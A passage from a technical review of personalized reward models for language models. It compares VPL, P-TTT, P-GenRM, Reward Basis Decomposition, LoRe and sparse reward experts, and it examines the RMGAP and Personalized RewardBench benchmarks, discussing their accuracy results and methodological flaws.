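The learned rewards had very different scales for different values of z, so a policy trained for many users could give too much weight to users whose rewards were on a larger scale. Poddar and colleagues replaced each raw score with the average probability, given z, that the answer would beat others in the dataset. This is a Borda count for a single user, so it puts users' rewards on a common scale without mixing different people's preferences.

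VPL can also use the encoder's uncertainty to ask a new user to label the pairs that would reveal the most about z. In simulated robot tasks, this gave the same performance with half as many questions.

### The experiments of 2024

Poddar and colleagues had no large dataset of real users with divergent preferences, so they built simulated datasets. In one of these, Pets, two types of user rank four animals. They agree on the best and the worst but disagree on the order of the middle two.

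The other datasets use UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers with separate scores for several qualities. UF-P-2 has two users, one who always chooses the more helpful answer and another who always chooses the more honest one. UF-P-4 has four users, each choosing by a different quality. Poddar and colleagues removed pairs on which all the users agreed or had no preference.

The table gives pairwise accuracy, in percent, for reward models built on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

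| Method | Pets, conflicting pairs only | Pets, all pairs | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | 63.3 | 94.9 | 49.8 | 53.5 |
| Distributional preference learning | 70.6 | 95.0 | 49.6 | 52.9 |
| VPL | 100 | 100 | 74.8 | 61.5 |

The pooled model scored 94.9% on Pets because the users agree on most pairs. On the pairs where they disagree, it was right 63% of the time, which was above 50% only because one type of user was more common. High accuracy on a test set made up mainly of general preferences can therefore hide an almost complete failure on customized ones.

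On UF-P-2, the pooled model was bound to score about 50%, because the two users give opposite labels to every remaining pair. VPL's 25-point advantage shows that it can use information about the user, but doesn't measure how much a typical user would gain. The test also makes users unusually easy to identify, since any one past choice is enough in principle to tell the two types apart. Judging which answer is more helpful and which is more honest remains difficult.

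UF-P-4 is harder because some users agree on some pairs, and VPL's advantage there was only 8 points.

VPL still beat the other methods on the UltraFeedback data when Poddar and colleagues reversed a quarter of the user's labels given to the encoder. When they reversed half, so that the labels contained no information, VPL did about as well as the pooled model.

These simulated users have customized preferences only in a limited sense. Almost everyone values both helpfulness and honesty, and the users differ in which of the two determines their choice. Real people make such trade-offs too, as the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness showed, but they also have tastes that no weighting of a few general qualities would reproduce.

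### Other ways to supply information about the user

*Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) compared VPL with several newer approaches. The simplest puts the user's past choices in the prompt and relies on the reward model to infer the pattern. Another first summarizes the choices in writing. VPL and similar methods use learned embeddings, which are compact but can lose detail. Developers can also adapt some of the reward model's parameters to each user, though this takes extra computation and can fit a handful of choices too closely.

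Meta reward modelling limits that risk by giving all users the same small set of reward functions and adapting only the weights that combine them. Training is meant to produce starting weights that can be adjusted quickly to a new user from a few of their choices, which is why it is called "meta-learning".

Models made little use of the preferences shown by a user's past choices in the prompt. Wang and colleagues swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a user's history, which reversed the correct prediction for a new pair. Among predictions that had been right before the swap, only 14% changed. On UF-P-2, including the history raised one model's accuracy on its training pairs from 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on new pairs was only 53%. The model had apparently learned shortcuts, such as associations with particular past questions, instead of what the user liked. Adding an instruction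 to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help.

Their alternative, preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), writes the labels directly into a small part of the network. Let k be the network's internal vector at the end of an answer. In a simplified version with one adapted layer, the past choices change a new answer's score by

change = c × Σ (k(chosen) − k(rejected)) · k(new),

where the sum runs over the user's past pairs and c is a positive constant. A new answer gains points if it resembles the answers this user chose more than those they rejected. Reversing all the labels reverses the change exactly. The final prediction can still stay the same if the shared part of the model favors one answer strongly enough. In the label-swapping test, 78% of P-TTT's predictions changed.

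P-TTT adapts to a user with only a forward pass. Putting past choices in the prompt took 1.7 to 1.8 times as long, and fine-tuning the model for each user took 6 to 10 times as long.

The comparison used the datasets UF-P-2, UF-P-4 and PersonalLLM. Each user in PersonalLLM is a different weighted combination of ten existing reward models. Training uses 100 of these users, and testing adds 20 unseen ones. Each method received four past choices per prediction. The table shows pairwise accuracy, in percent, for models built on Llama-3.2-1B.

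| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | 49.9 | 58.5 | 50.0 |
| Past choices in the prompt | 51.9 | 60.1 | 56.0 |
| Written summary | 51.4 | 58.7 | 50.8 |
| VPL | 50.2 | 58.6 | 50.0 |
| Meta reward modelling | 70.7 | 62.3 | 57.4 |
| P-TTT | 74.5 | 64.6 | 62.5 |

The two methods that adapt parameters did best on all three datasets. But on UF-P-4 and PersonalLLM, even P-TTT was only 6 and 12.5 points above the pooled model, respectively, although each user's preferences follow a fixed formula. Identifying which of two users made four choices is easy, but inferring a mixture of ten reward models from so few choices is much harder.

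VPL scored about 50% on UF-P-2, which is hard to reconcile with the 75% that Poddar and colleagues had reported. Wang and colleagues used the original code and tuned it as its developers recommended, but with different underlying language models. The data may have differed too, since the pooled model's accuracy on UF-P-4 was five points higher than in 2024. VPL may have scored lower because its encoder stopped distinguishing between users. That would minimize the KL term and leave a pooled model, which would score the same as VPL did here. Neither paper tests this explanation. For now, the 2024 results are evidence that VPL can work, but not that it works reliably.

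Simulated users are useful for this research because their correct answers are known, and Wang and colleagues could not have run the label-swapping test without them. But a simulated user never changes their mind, misreads an answer or wants something that the dataset's designers didn't score. Every user in these three datasets is also defined by a combination of existing scores, which suits methods that look for a few hidden dimensions.

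### Results on people's own choices

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested personalized reward models on real people's choices from Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Other researchers had already filtered both datasets to keep difficult examples where personalization seemed likely to matter. The figures are pairwise accuracies, in percent, for models built on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
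|---|---|---|
| VPL | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| Reward model with a written persona (SynthesizeMe) | 69.8 | 62.8 |
| P-GenRM | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| P-GenRM, averaging 24 evaluations | 75.9 | 68.1 |

The pooled model beat VPL by nine points on Chatbot Arena and five on PRISM. Two other personalized methods did about as badly as VPL. Real users share many preferences, so a pooled model starts well above 50%. A personalized model has to learn those shared preferences at least as well before information about the user can give it an advantage. UF-P-2 couldn't reveal this weakness because Poddar and colleagues had removed every pair the users agreed on.

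P-GenRM represents the user with a short written persona and a weighted rubric, which it generates for the current request from the user's past choices and any stated criteria. It then scores both answers against the rubric. Because it writes a new rubric each time, it can account for a person who wants brief answers while driving and more expressive ones in casual conversation. It therefore fits Cheng and colleagues' definition of customized preferences, which includes scenarios, more closely than VPL does.

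Zhang and colleagues first trained the model on evaluations written by OpenAI's o3. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of

0.5 × coverage of the user's criteria + 1 × correct choice,

where another language model judged the coverage on a scale from 0 to 1. A final stage used progressively harder examples. The extra accuracy in the last row of the table comes from generating 16 rubrics for the user and eight for people with similar tastes, and adding the two average scores.

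P-GenRM's advantage over the pooled model can't all be due to personalization, because it also reasons in writing before giving a score. Changing whose preferences it uses gives stronger evidence of the effect of personalization. Rubrics from similar users can help fill gaps in a user's history, but they are a poor substitute for it. With eight rubrics from similar users and none from the user, accuracy was 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, below the pooled model on both. With 16 of the user's own rubrics, increasing the number of similar users from eight to 16 also lowered accuracy by more than three points.

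An experiment without fine-tuning gave a similar result on PRISM. An 8-billion-parameter language model acting as a judge was right 52.0% of the time by default, 53.0% when given demographic information and 56.2% when given past choices. The small gain from demographic information fits the earlier evidence that demographic groups only weakly predict which answers people prefer.

### When differences between users help

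Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, calls the evidence for personalized methods mixed, citing other work in which pooled models often matched or beat them. Kang's theory concerns when users' choices contain enough information for personalization to work. It assumes that all users judge answers by the same features and differ only in how much weight they give each one.

The differences between users that cause trouble for pooled models also make these features learnable. If everybody weighs detail and humor in the same proportion, their choices show how answers score on that mixture, but not on detail and humor separately. A model can separate the two if some users care more about detail and others more about humor. Kang's condition requires users' weights to vary enough to reveal every feature difference that could change somebody's best answer. With J features, J users are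 enough if their weights are linearly independent, meaning that no user's weights are a linear combination of the others'.

Kang measures regret, the value a user loses when the model recommends something other than the best answer. If the condition holds, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. With a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons needed to bring expected regret below ε grows only with log(1/ε). If the condition fails, in the worst case total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. This growth can be slow, so a lack of diversity doesn't make personalization useless.

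The theorem also requires each user to have one answer to each prompt that is better than the others by some minimum gap. This excludes the many everyday requests for which two answers would suit someone equally well. Kang tested the theory only on simulated users. In the main experiment, ten users with ten features supplied 400,000 comparisons, or about 40,000 each, and regret became rare early in the run. But real participants, such as PRISM's, supply far fewer comparisons, and the theory doesn't guarantee that a reward model can learn much about a person from so few.

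## Reward Basis Decomposition: separating shared from individual preferences

Several personalized reward models assume, as Kang's theory does, that users weigh the same features differently. A developer can then learn the features from everyone's choices and only a few weights from each person's own choices. But such a model may get all its accuracy from what users have in common. Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) to measure the shared and individual contributions separately. On PRISM and Community Alignment, they found no reliable contribution from the individual part.

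### A few rewards for everyone

The idea of shared features comes from recommender systems. No customer rates every film, so a recommender assumes that a few underlying dimensions explain most people's ratings. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, applied this to reward models. Their method, low-rank reward modelling, replaces the single score with B base rewards and gives each user u a weight for each one:

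r_u(x, y) = w_u1 R_1(x, y) + … + w_uB R_B(x, y),

where x is the prompt and y the answer. The weights can't be negative and must sum to 1, so a user's reward is a weighted average of the base rewards. Training fits the base rewards and everyone's weights together, using the usual ranking loss. For a new user, the developer keeps the base rewards fixed and fits only the weights.

Other methods use the same form. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* infers a user's weights from about ten responses. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which introduced meta reward modelling, combines only two base functions in its experiments.

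In their experiments, Bose and colleagues built the base rewards on Skywork-Reward, an existing general-purpose reward model. Skywork-Reward turns a prompt and answer into an embedding of 4,096 numbers, and each base reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights define a direction in the embedding space, and an answer scores higher the further its embedding lies along that direction.

Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe reached a pairwise accuracy of 71.0% on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a pooled model on the same embeddings and 58.0% for Skywork without further training. The dataset had fewer than four training examples per user on average, and LoRe did as well on new users as on those it was trained on. Eldagla and colleagues later found an error in the released code that casts doubt on these figures.

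Even without the error, the comparison wouldn't show how much the individual weights contribute. If every user had nearly the same weights, LoRe would effectively be a pooled model, but it could still beat another pooled model that was fitted less well.

### Splitting the weights

RBD divides each user's weights into a population term and a personal deviation:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u,

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δ_u).

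Here e is the embedding, V is a matrix whose columns are the K shared directions, w̄ is the vector of population weights, and δ_u is user u's deviation from those weights. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves a pooled reward model with a single "population direction", Vw̄. The resulting change in accuracy measures how much the personal terms contribute.

This example uses two directions, detail and humor, and two answers. Answer A scores 2 for detail and 0 for humor, and answer B scores 1 for detail and 2 for humor. The population's weights are 0.8 for detail and 0.1 for humor. Carla's deviation from these weights is (0, +0.6), and Dev's is (0, −0.6).

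| Whose weights | Detail, humor | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.8, 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 65% |
| Carla | 0.8, 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 35% |
| Dev | 0.8, −0.5 | 1.6 | −0.2 | 86% |

If a developer deletes the deviations, the model predicts a 65% chance of A for both Dev and Carla. It still picks the right answer for Dev but the wrong one for Carla.

LoRe wouldn't allow Dev's weight of −0.5 for humor. The lowest weight it allows is 0, which would represent him as indifferent to jokes rather than annoyed by them. With only these two directions, LoRe could never predict that he would choose the more serious of two equally detailed answers. To predict that, it would need a third direction that rewards seriousness.

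Eldagla and colleagues demonstrated this on artificial users with opposing tastes. With one direction, LoRe was 50.9% accurate and RBD was 89.0% accurate. With two directions, LoRe reached 88.8% because it could use opposite directions for opposite tastes. Negative weights mattered much less for real annotators. When they fitted one direction to 200 people in five separate runs, only 13 of the 1,000 weights were negative.

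Allowing negative weights makes the individual directions harder to interpret, because one could replace the detail and humor directions with their sum and difference and adjust everyone's weights to match without changing any prediction. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only the combined directions, Vw̄ and V(w̄ + δ_u), which stay the same under such a change.

They fit the model by minimizing

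loss = average ranking loss + λ_pop ‖Vw̄‖² + λ_δ × (average of ‖Vδ_u‖² over users).

The two penalties discourage large weights. With a higher λ_δ, it takes stronger evidence to move a user's weights away from the population's. The penalties also determine how the weights are divided between the population and individual deviations. The labels alone can't determine this division, because adding 0.1 to a population weight and subtracting 0.1 from every user's corresponding deviation would leave the predictions unchanged.

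### Results on real annotators

Eldagla and colleagues took 200 annotators from Community Alignment. Each had at least 50 usable English preference pairs, and the median was 225. They held out whole conversation turns for testing, because pairs from the same turn share answers. They also used 1,029 participants from PRISM, with 15,754 held-out pairs and a median of 15 per person. They used Skywork's embeddings throughout and left its parameters unchanged.

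On Community Alignment, Skywork's original score was 63.97% accurate. RBD was about 3.0 percentage points more accurate than Skywork, and LoRe, trained on the same data as RBD, was 3.2 points less accurate than Skywork. LoRe had largely memorized its training pairs, with 99.5% accuracy on them but only 61% on new ones. RBD was 72.5% accurate on its training pairs and 67% on new ones.

Deleting all the personal terms changed RBD's accuracy by −0.07 points, with a spread of ±0.19 points across runs. Varying λ_δ, the penalty on personal terms, from 0 to 16 made no difference beyond noise. Personal terms also didn't help for the annotators with the most data, including the 141 with at least 200 pairs and the 37 with at least 250.

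Eldagla and colleagues then trained the model on 140 annotators and adapted it to 60 others. For these new users, they kept the shared directions and population weights fixed and learned only the deviations. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent.

| Pairs from each new user | Skywork's original score | Population direction | After adapting to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 65.4 |
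| 10 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 65.5 |
| 25 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 66.3 |
| 50 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 66.1 |

Adaptation never beat the population direction, which suggests that a developer using this model could skip adaptation. The experiment doesn't establish that adaptation is harmful, because the decrease at five pairs was about as large as its uncertainty.

They also scored each person's choices with a direction fitted to someone else. If the personal terms captured individual taste, this swap should have lowered accuracy, but the difference in accuracy was approximately zero on both PRISM and Community Alignment.

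### How general is the shared direction?

The population direction transfers well to other people in the same dataset. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment annotators in half and fitted a direction to each half. The first half's direction was 67.0% accurate on the second half's choices, compared with 67.2% for the second half's own direction. OpenAI had found similar transfer between groups of annotators, but in a much narrower pool.

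The direction transfers badly between datasets. The direction learned from PRISM scored 59.8% on Community Alignment, below Skywork's 63.6% and the 70.5% scored by the direction learned from Community Alignment itself. These figures come from a single split of the data, on which the Community Alignment direction beat Skywork by more than it did in the main experiment. PRISM and Community Alignment differ in their prompts and answers as well as their annotators. Nearly everyone who labelled a dataset can therefore share a preference that is not universal in Cheng and colleagues' sense.

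The shared preference is also hard to put into words. Eldagla and colleagues compared the population direction with directions for 11 named qualities, derived from contrasting answers written by a language model. The population direction pointed slightly towards confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity and formatting, but the cosines were all below 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The directions for the qualities also depended on which model had written the answers. For repetition, two models gave nearly unrelated directions, with a slightly negative cosine. A simple preference for length doesn't explain the population direction either, since word count predicted only 50.8% of choices.

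### Could the method have missed individual tastes?

A method that can't detect individual preferences would also find no benefit from personal terms. To test for this, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users, each of whom favors some of ten qualities and dislikes others. All of them judge answers from the same pool of 1,200, and users disagree about which answer is better in 37% of distinct pairs.

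On the artificial users, one direction fitted to the whole population was 52.2% accurate, and Skywork's original score was 48.0% accurate. A user's own direction was 91.1% accurate, compared with about 58% for another user's direction. Each artificial user had about 240 pairs, close to the median in Community Alignment, so RBD can learn strong individual tastes from that much data.

But the artificial users were easier to model than people. Eldagla and colleagues generated the users' choices from a linear formula on the embeddings, the same kind that RBD fits, and removed pairs on which a user was nearly indifferent. Even then, RBD matched only about half of the users to their own true direction when the options included every user's true direction.

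They also tested RBD by adding an artificial preference to PRISM's real embeddings. They removed users' existing preference along one direction, then added a signal of known strength that gave two groups of users opposite preferences along it. With no signal, RBD's accuracy was 54%. With a signal half as large as the typical difference between two answers, it reached 83%, and fifteen pairs per user were enough.

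This is good evidence against a strong two-way split in PRISM of the kind they planted, but the planted signal was large. If differences between answers were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, the part along any one direction would be about 1/64 of the total. The planted signal was 32 times that size. Real embeddings are less evenly spread, so the comparison is rough, but the test could easily have missed subtler differences in taste.

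### What the missing gain may mean

Eldagla and colleagues limit their conclusion to what RBD can recover from these datasets and embeddings. They don't claim individual preferences are absent, and they note that they tested only two datasets and one underlying reward model.

Individual preferences may exist but usually be too weak to reverse the population's choice. In the example above, if Carla's deviation for humor were 0.2 instead of 0.6, the gap between A and B would shrink from 0.6 to 0.2, and her chance of choosing A would fall from 65% to 55%. Both models would still predict A and have the same pairwise accuracy. A measure that uses the predicted probabilities, such as the ranking loss, could still show a difference between the models.

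Too little data or overly similar answers could plausibly explain the lack of gain on PRISM. Both explanations are less plausible for Community Alignment, where people with more than 200 pairs showed no gain and Zhang and colleagues had deliberately collected contrasting answers. Still, 250 pairs may not be enough if a person's tastes involve many features or if they often choose inconsistently.

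The frozen embeddings may also be part of the problem. Skywork's developers trained it to score each response the same way for everyone, which may have weakened information about qualities on which people disagree. Bose and colleagues describe a version of LoRe that also adjusts the model's earlier layers, which could recover some of this information. Neither their experiments nor those of Eldagla and colleagues used this version.

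Perhaps the weakest assumption is that a user's weights stay the same for every request. Someone may enjoy jokes in casual conversation and dislike them in medical advice. If these situations are equally common, the best fixed weight for humor could be close to zero, and the model would miss both preferences. P-GenRM avoids this by generating a new rubric for each request, which may be one reason it beat a pooled model on PRISM.

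### The error in LoRe's code

Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe with the code that Bose and colleagues had released, and found two errors. The more serious one was that, when preparing preference pairs, the code passed the chosen answer to the embedding model as ordinary text but the rejected answer as a Python list. The rejected answer therefore appeared with brackets and quotation marks around it, and a reward model could identify it without learning anything about people's preferences.

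The held-out pairs had the same formatting as the training pairs, so testing on them didn't expose the problem, and accuracy was about 98%. After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers the same way and removed pairs with an empty rejected answer, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than Skywork alone.

The other error was in the starting point. LoRe can keep its base rewards close to the original reward model's direction, but the code had extracted unrelated numbers from inside the network. Eldagla and colleagues corrected this as well. For their main comparison, they turned off the part of the loss that uses this direction, the setting most favorable to LoRe.

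According to Eldagla and colleagues, private correspondence with LoRe's developers indicates that the formatting error affected the published accuracies. They summarize the correspondence but don't quote it.

That account doesn't fully explain the discrepancy, since the published PRISM accuracy was 71.0%, not 98%. The brackets reveal the answer for every user, so a pooled model trained on the faulty data should have learned to detect them too. Yet the published pooled model scored only 62.5%. The published accuracy for Skywork alone, 58.0%, was also close to the corrected 59.0%. The published results may therefore have come from a different version of the code or data. Until someone explains the difference or publishes corrected results, the 71.0% is poor evidence that personalization works on PRISM.

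Kang cites LoRe as one of two studies in which personalized methods beat pooled ones, so after the correction the evidence is less evenly balanced than Kang's account suggests. *One Adapts to Any* also uses PRISM and Skywork embeddings. This overlap doesn't show that it inherited the error, but any study that reused LoRe's preprocessing would need to be checked for it.

### Sparse reward experts

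Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, report much larger gains from another method that combines several rewards. They use a "mixture of experts", a set of small scoring functions built on a frozen reward model. A network called the router reads the prompt and decides how much weight each expert receives:

r(x, y) = π_1(x) r_1(x, y) + … + π_K(x) r_K(x, y).

The weights π depend on the prompt, so the combination can change between requests. LoRe and RBD instead give each user one set of weights for all requests.

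Experts trained in the ordinary way were nearly interchangeable. The router gave them almost equal weight, and their rankings tended to agree. Wang and colleagues therefore added three terms to the loss. The first encourages the router to rely on few experts for each prompt, and the second encourages it to use all the experts across the dataset. The third penalizes experts for ranking the same pairs of answers similarly.

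With these changes, the experts began to specialize by task when trained on general preference data. One handled competitive mathematics problems, another requests for summaries, and another harmful or illegal requests. These are differences between scenarios rather than people, so the experts learned only part of what Cheng and colleagues meant by customized preferences.

To adapt the model to a new preference, Wang and colleagues froze the experts and retrained only the router. They tested it on Pitis and colleagues' synthetic pairs, in which the better answer depends on a stated criterion. They used seven criteria, such as humor and scientific rigor, with 50 examples for each. The sparse model gained 25.8 points, rising from 46.3% to 72.1%, while a conventional mixture with the same architecture and adaptation method gained 9.6 points.

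That comparison is a fair test of whether specialized experts help, but not of whether real people's tastes differ enough to make personalization useful. The model began below 50% because most criteria favor answers that a general reward model tends to score lower. Accuracy rose from 30% to 81% on humor, and from 79% to 84% on factual accuracy, which general preferences already reward.

The improvement also shrank when the preferences were less clear-cut. For the simulated users in PersonalLLM, sparse experts gained 2.5 points, while two other mixtures lost 0.7 and 0.9. When Wang and colleagues trained a policy with adapted reward models, another model judged its answers better in 53% of comparisons for creativity, compared with 45.5% for a policy trained with the unadapted reward model. Much of the reward model's 31-point gain in accuracy on creativity therefore did not carry over to the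 answers.

Still, the experiment makes it less likely that the gain on real annotators was missing because the frozen reward model's embeddings lacked information about qualities on which users disagree. Wang and colleagues also kept their reward model frozen, and its embeddings contained enough information to distinguish preferences for humor, creativity and rigor. A general reward model evidently doesn't have to discard all such information, although theirs was a different model from Skywork and the test answers differed clearly on the relevant quality.

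### Choosing a fair baseline

The studies measure gains against different baselines. All accuracies in the table are percentages.

| Study and test | Source of the labels | Baseline | Baseline accuracy | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues, PRISM, as published | Real participants | Separate pooled model | 62.5 | 71.0 |
| Bose and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Real annotators | Separate pooled model | 63.7 | 66.5 |
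| Eldagla and colleagues, Community Alignment | Real annotators | Same model without personal terms | about 67 | about 67 |
| Wang and colleagues, seven criteria | Synthetic pairs | Same model before adaptation | 46.3 | 72.1 |

Comparing a personalized model with a separately fitted pooled model can overstate the benefit of personalization. On PRISM, Eldagla and colleagues fitted a single pooled direction by ordinary logistic regression and obtained 57.6%. RBD's population direction, which also contains no information about the user, reached 63.3%. Since these two ways of fitting shared preferences differed by almost six points, a personalized model that beats a pooled one by less than that may only have learned the shared preferences better.

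The result on Reddit summaries is better evidence for LoRe, because Eldagla and colleagues didn't examine that dataset and the formatting error may not affect it. Bose and colleagues learned the base rewards from 20 of the dataset's 40 annotators. LoRe beat the pooled model by 5.6 points with 100 examples from each of those 20 people, but by only 2.8 points with 150, mainly because the pooled model had improved. Annotators had labelled about 4,000 pairs each on average, half of which were available for training, so the pooled model was trained on only a small share of the data. If it kept improving with more data, the gap might shrink further or disappear.

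*PAL* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), which represents each user as a mixture of learned prototypes, also reports gains on Reddit summaries. It was 36% more accurate for new users than the previous best method, but that margin may be large because the baseline was poor. When Bose and colleagues tested PAL, it was 64% to 65% accurate for new users, compared with 60% to 64% for their pooled model. If PAL's accuracy was similar in the original study, the previous best method was no better than chance for new users.

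Some tests are also too small to be conclusive. *EXACT* (2026) evaluates personalization on ten PRISM users with about 20 pairs each. Even if it used all of these roughly 200 pairs for testing, the standard error of a method's accuracy would be more than three percentage points, which is larger than many reported gains.

*PRISM-X* (2026) found that people who judged answers without knowing their source consistently preferred those from models fine-tuned on PRISM. This preference is more relevant than a gain in pairwise accuracy, but neither result shows whether a model learned what each person likes or what most participants like. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by comparing a model tuned on a person's own choices with one tuned on somebody else's, as Eldagla and colleagues did with reward directions.

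## Personalized RewardBench and RMGAP: testing reward models on customized preferences

Pitis and colleagues' inequality separates misjudging which answer fits a known preference from being wrong about the preference itself. Two benchmarks nearly test these errors separately. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) puts the preference in the prompt. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes it from a rubric, a list of points the user wanted the answer to cover, which the reward model doesn't see. Existing reward models made many mistakes on both. Much of their success on Personalized RewardBench probably came from applying general standards. There is also only weak evidence that scores on this benchmark predict a policy's quality.

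### RMGAP: four styles for one request

Zhou and Li started from 3,371 requests in public datasets. These covered chat, creative writing, mathematics and coding, and harmless questions that sound dangerous. Language models answered each request in four styles. A style consists of a level from 1 to 5 on each of five dimensions:

- formality
- conciseness
- technicality
- objectivity
- structural coherence

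The levels of any two styles had to differ by at least 8 in total, which ruled out close variants. For example, one answer might be very formal and terse, and another casual and verbose.

A language model then read all four answers and wrote a new request for each one, describing a situation in which that answer would fit best. In a set explaining armed robbery, the formal, terse answer goes with a request from someone preparing legal documents, and a casual, longer one goes with a request from someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers. Zhou and Li added two paraphrases of every request, filtered the results with language models, checked the mathematics and code automatically, and inspected a random 20% by hand. The final benchmark has 1,097 sets, each with four answers and 12 prompts.

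The instructions for writing these requests ruled out explicit style labels such as "formal" or "concise", but the requests can still state the desired style quite directly. The legal request is for a "precise, objective definition", and another is for "just the basics, no legal jargon". A reward model therefore doesn't have to infer much from the situation.

Each answer is the right choice for its own request and a wrong choice for the other three. In any pair, each answer is therefore preferred to the other under one of the requests, and the Domain-Specific Preference data had the same kind of reversal. But here the prompt shows which preference applies, so a pooled reward model can in principle get every comparison right. A model that ignored the prompt and always ranked the four answers in the same order would get exactly half the comparisons right, so a general preference for one style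 can't raise its score above that.

### What the RMGAP scores mean

Zhou and Li tested 24 combinations of models and scoring methods. They measured how often the model ranked the right answer first of four, how often it ranked the four answers in the same order under all three phrasings of a request, and pairwise accuracy. The table shows some of the results as percentages. The last row is a calculation, not a model they tested.

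| Model and scoring method | Pairs | Best of four | Same order for all phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, trained to give a score | 69.97 | 49.16 | 57.95 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking four answers at once | 69.77 | 49.27 | 16.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probability of judging the answer "good" | 66.81 | 43.82 | 34.58 |
| Qwen3-235B, score from 1 to 10 | 58.08 | 34.61 | 40.01 |
| Any model that ignores the prompt | 50 | 25 | 100 |

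The best models picked the right answer out of four about half the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Zhou and Li conclude that a model with high pairwise accuracy doesn't necessarily choose well among several answers. But part of the drop occurs because the right answer has to win three comparisons instead of one. If the three results were independent, 70% accuracy on pairs would give only 34% on sets of four (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). The models did better than that because their mistakes were concentrated on certain prompts.

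Consistency is useful only alongside accuracy, since a model that ignores the prompt is perfectly consistent. Two models trained with DPO kept the same order in 56% and 59% of cases, about as often as the Skywork model, but were right on only about 55% of pairs. The measure is also strict, because swapping the third and fourth answers counts as a failure even if the first stays the same. When a language model ranked all four answers at once, Zhou and Li shuffled them each time, so some of the model's inconsistency may come from the order of the answers rather than the prompt's phrasing.

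Some results below 50% are also misleading. Llama-3.1-8B scored 30% on pairs when it graded each answer from 1 to 10. A tie counts as a mistake, and whole-number grades often tie. A judge that tied on 40% of pairs and guessed on the rest would also score 30%. Zhou and Li also told these judges to grade relevance, accuracy and helpfulness, without mentioning whether the answer suited the person asking. With better instructions, the same models might follow the stated preference more closely.

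The labels are also open to doubt. The models wrote the four answers in response to the original request, before anyone had written the request that each answer was supposed to fit. Someone preparing legal documents might well prefer the fourth armed-robbery answer, which lists the elements of the offense, to the terse definition that Zhou and Li count as correct. Zhou and Li don't report how often human readers would choose the intended answer, so it isn't clear how far the 70% is below a realistic maximum. Pitis and colleagues' fine-tuned reward model did much better when given scenarios, but their pairs were easier by design.

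### Personalized RewardBench: a rubric the model doesn't see

Ma and colleagues built their benchmark from questions that people had posted about the arts, lifestyle and society. The questions and each person's earlier posts come from *LaMP-QA*, a dataset that Salemi and Zamani (2025) made for testing personalized answers. Each question has a rubric with about five aspects that the answer should cover. These aspects come from the question's narrative, the longer description that accompanies it (*Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization*, 2026).

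One person asked, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The rubric includes communication with the supervisor, a comparison of the proposed methodologies, and the effect on productivity and data collection. A reader could guess the first item from the question, but probably not the other two.

For each of the 2,830 questions, a language model wrote two answers of up to 100 words from the question and ten relevant earlier posts. For the chosen answer, Ma and colleagues also gave it the rubric as a list of aspects the user expected. For the rejected answer, they gave it the same list but told it to avoid those aspects. The label on each pair therefore comes from the instructions given to the model, and the person who asked the question never compared the answers.

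Five annotators then scored the answers from 1 to 5, and a final checker oversaw two rounds of corrections. The table shows the averages across all 2,830 pairs, calculated from Ma and colleagues' averages for each subject area.

| Quality | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.97 | 4.65 |
| Relevance | 4.98 | 4.55 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 4.94 | 4.41 |
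| Coverage of the personal rubric | 4.89 | 1.46 |

The two answers differ by far the most in how much of the rubric they cover, as Ma and colleagues intended. But the rejected answers also scored lower on every general quality in all three subject areas, so it is too strong to conclude, as they do, that the two answers are equally good in general and differ only in how well they suit the user.

The PhD example suggests why. The question was whether to tell the supervisor, but the rejected answer advises the student to move towards more interesting topics and never mentions the supervisor. Avoiding the rubric made the answer miss the question, which almost any reader would count as a fault, whatever their personal preferences.

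### Why models beat chance without knowing the user

In their main test, Ma and colleagues gave the reward models only the question and the two answers. The best result was Gemini-3-Flash's 75.94% on lifestyle questions, and its average over all the pairs was about 74.8%. When they gave the same model the rubric and the user's earlier posts, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%, depending on the subject area.

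If the preferences were purely personal, a model that knew nothing about the user should score about 50%. Ma and colleagues explain the difference by an overlap between personal rubrics and general standards. Advice to talk openly with a supervisor, for example, is also ordinary professional etiquette. Their results give a rough measure of this overlap. Without information about the user, Gemini-3-Flash covered about half the distance between chance and its accuracy with the rubric:

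(74.8 − 50) / (98.5 − 50) ≈ 0.51.

The overlap could be larger, since a better general judge might score above 74.8%. But some of the 0.51 may come from the instruction to avoid the rubric, which can make an answer worse by anyone's standards.

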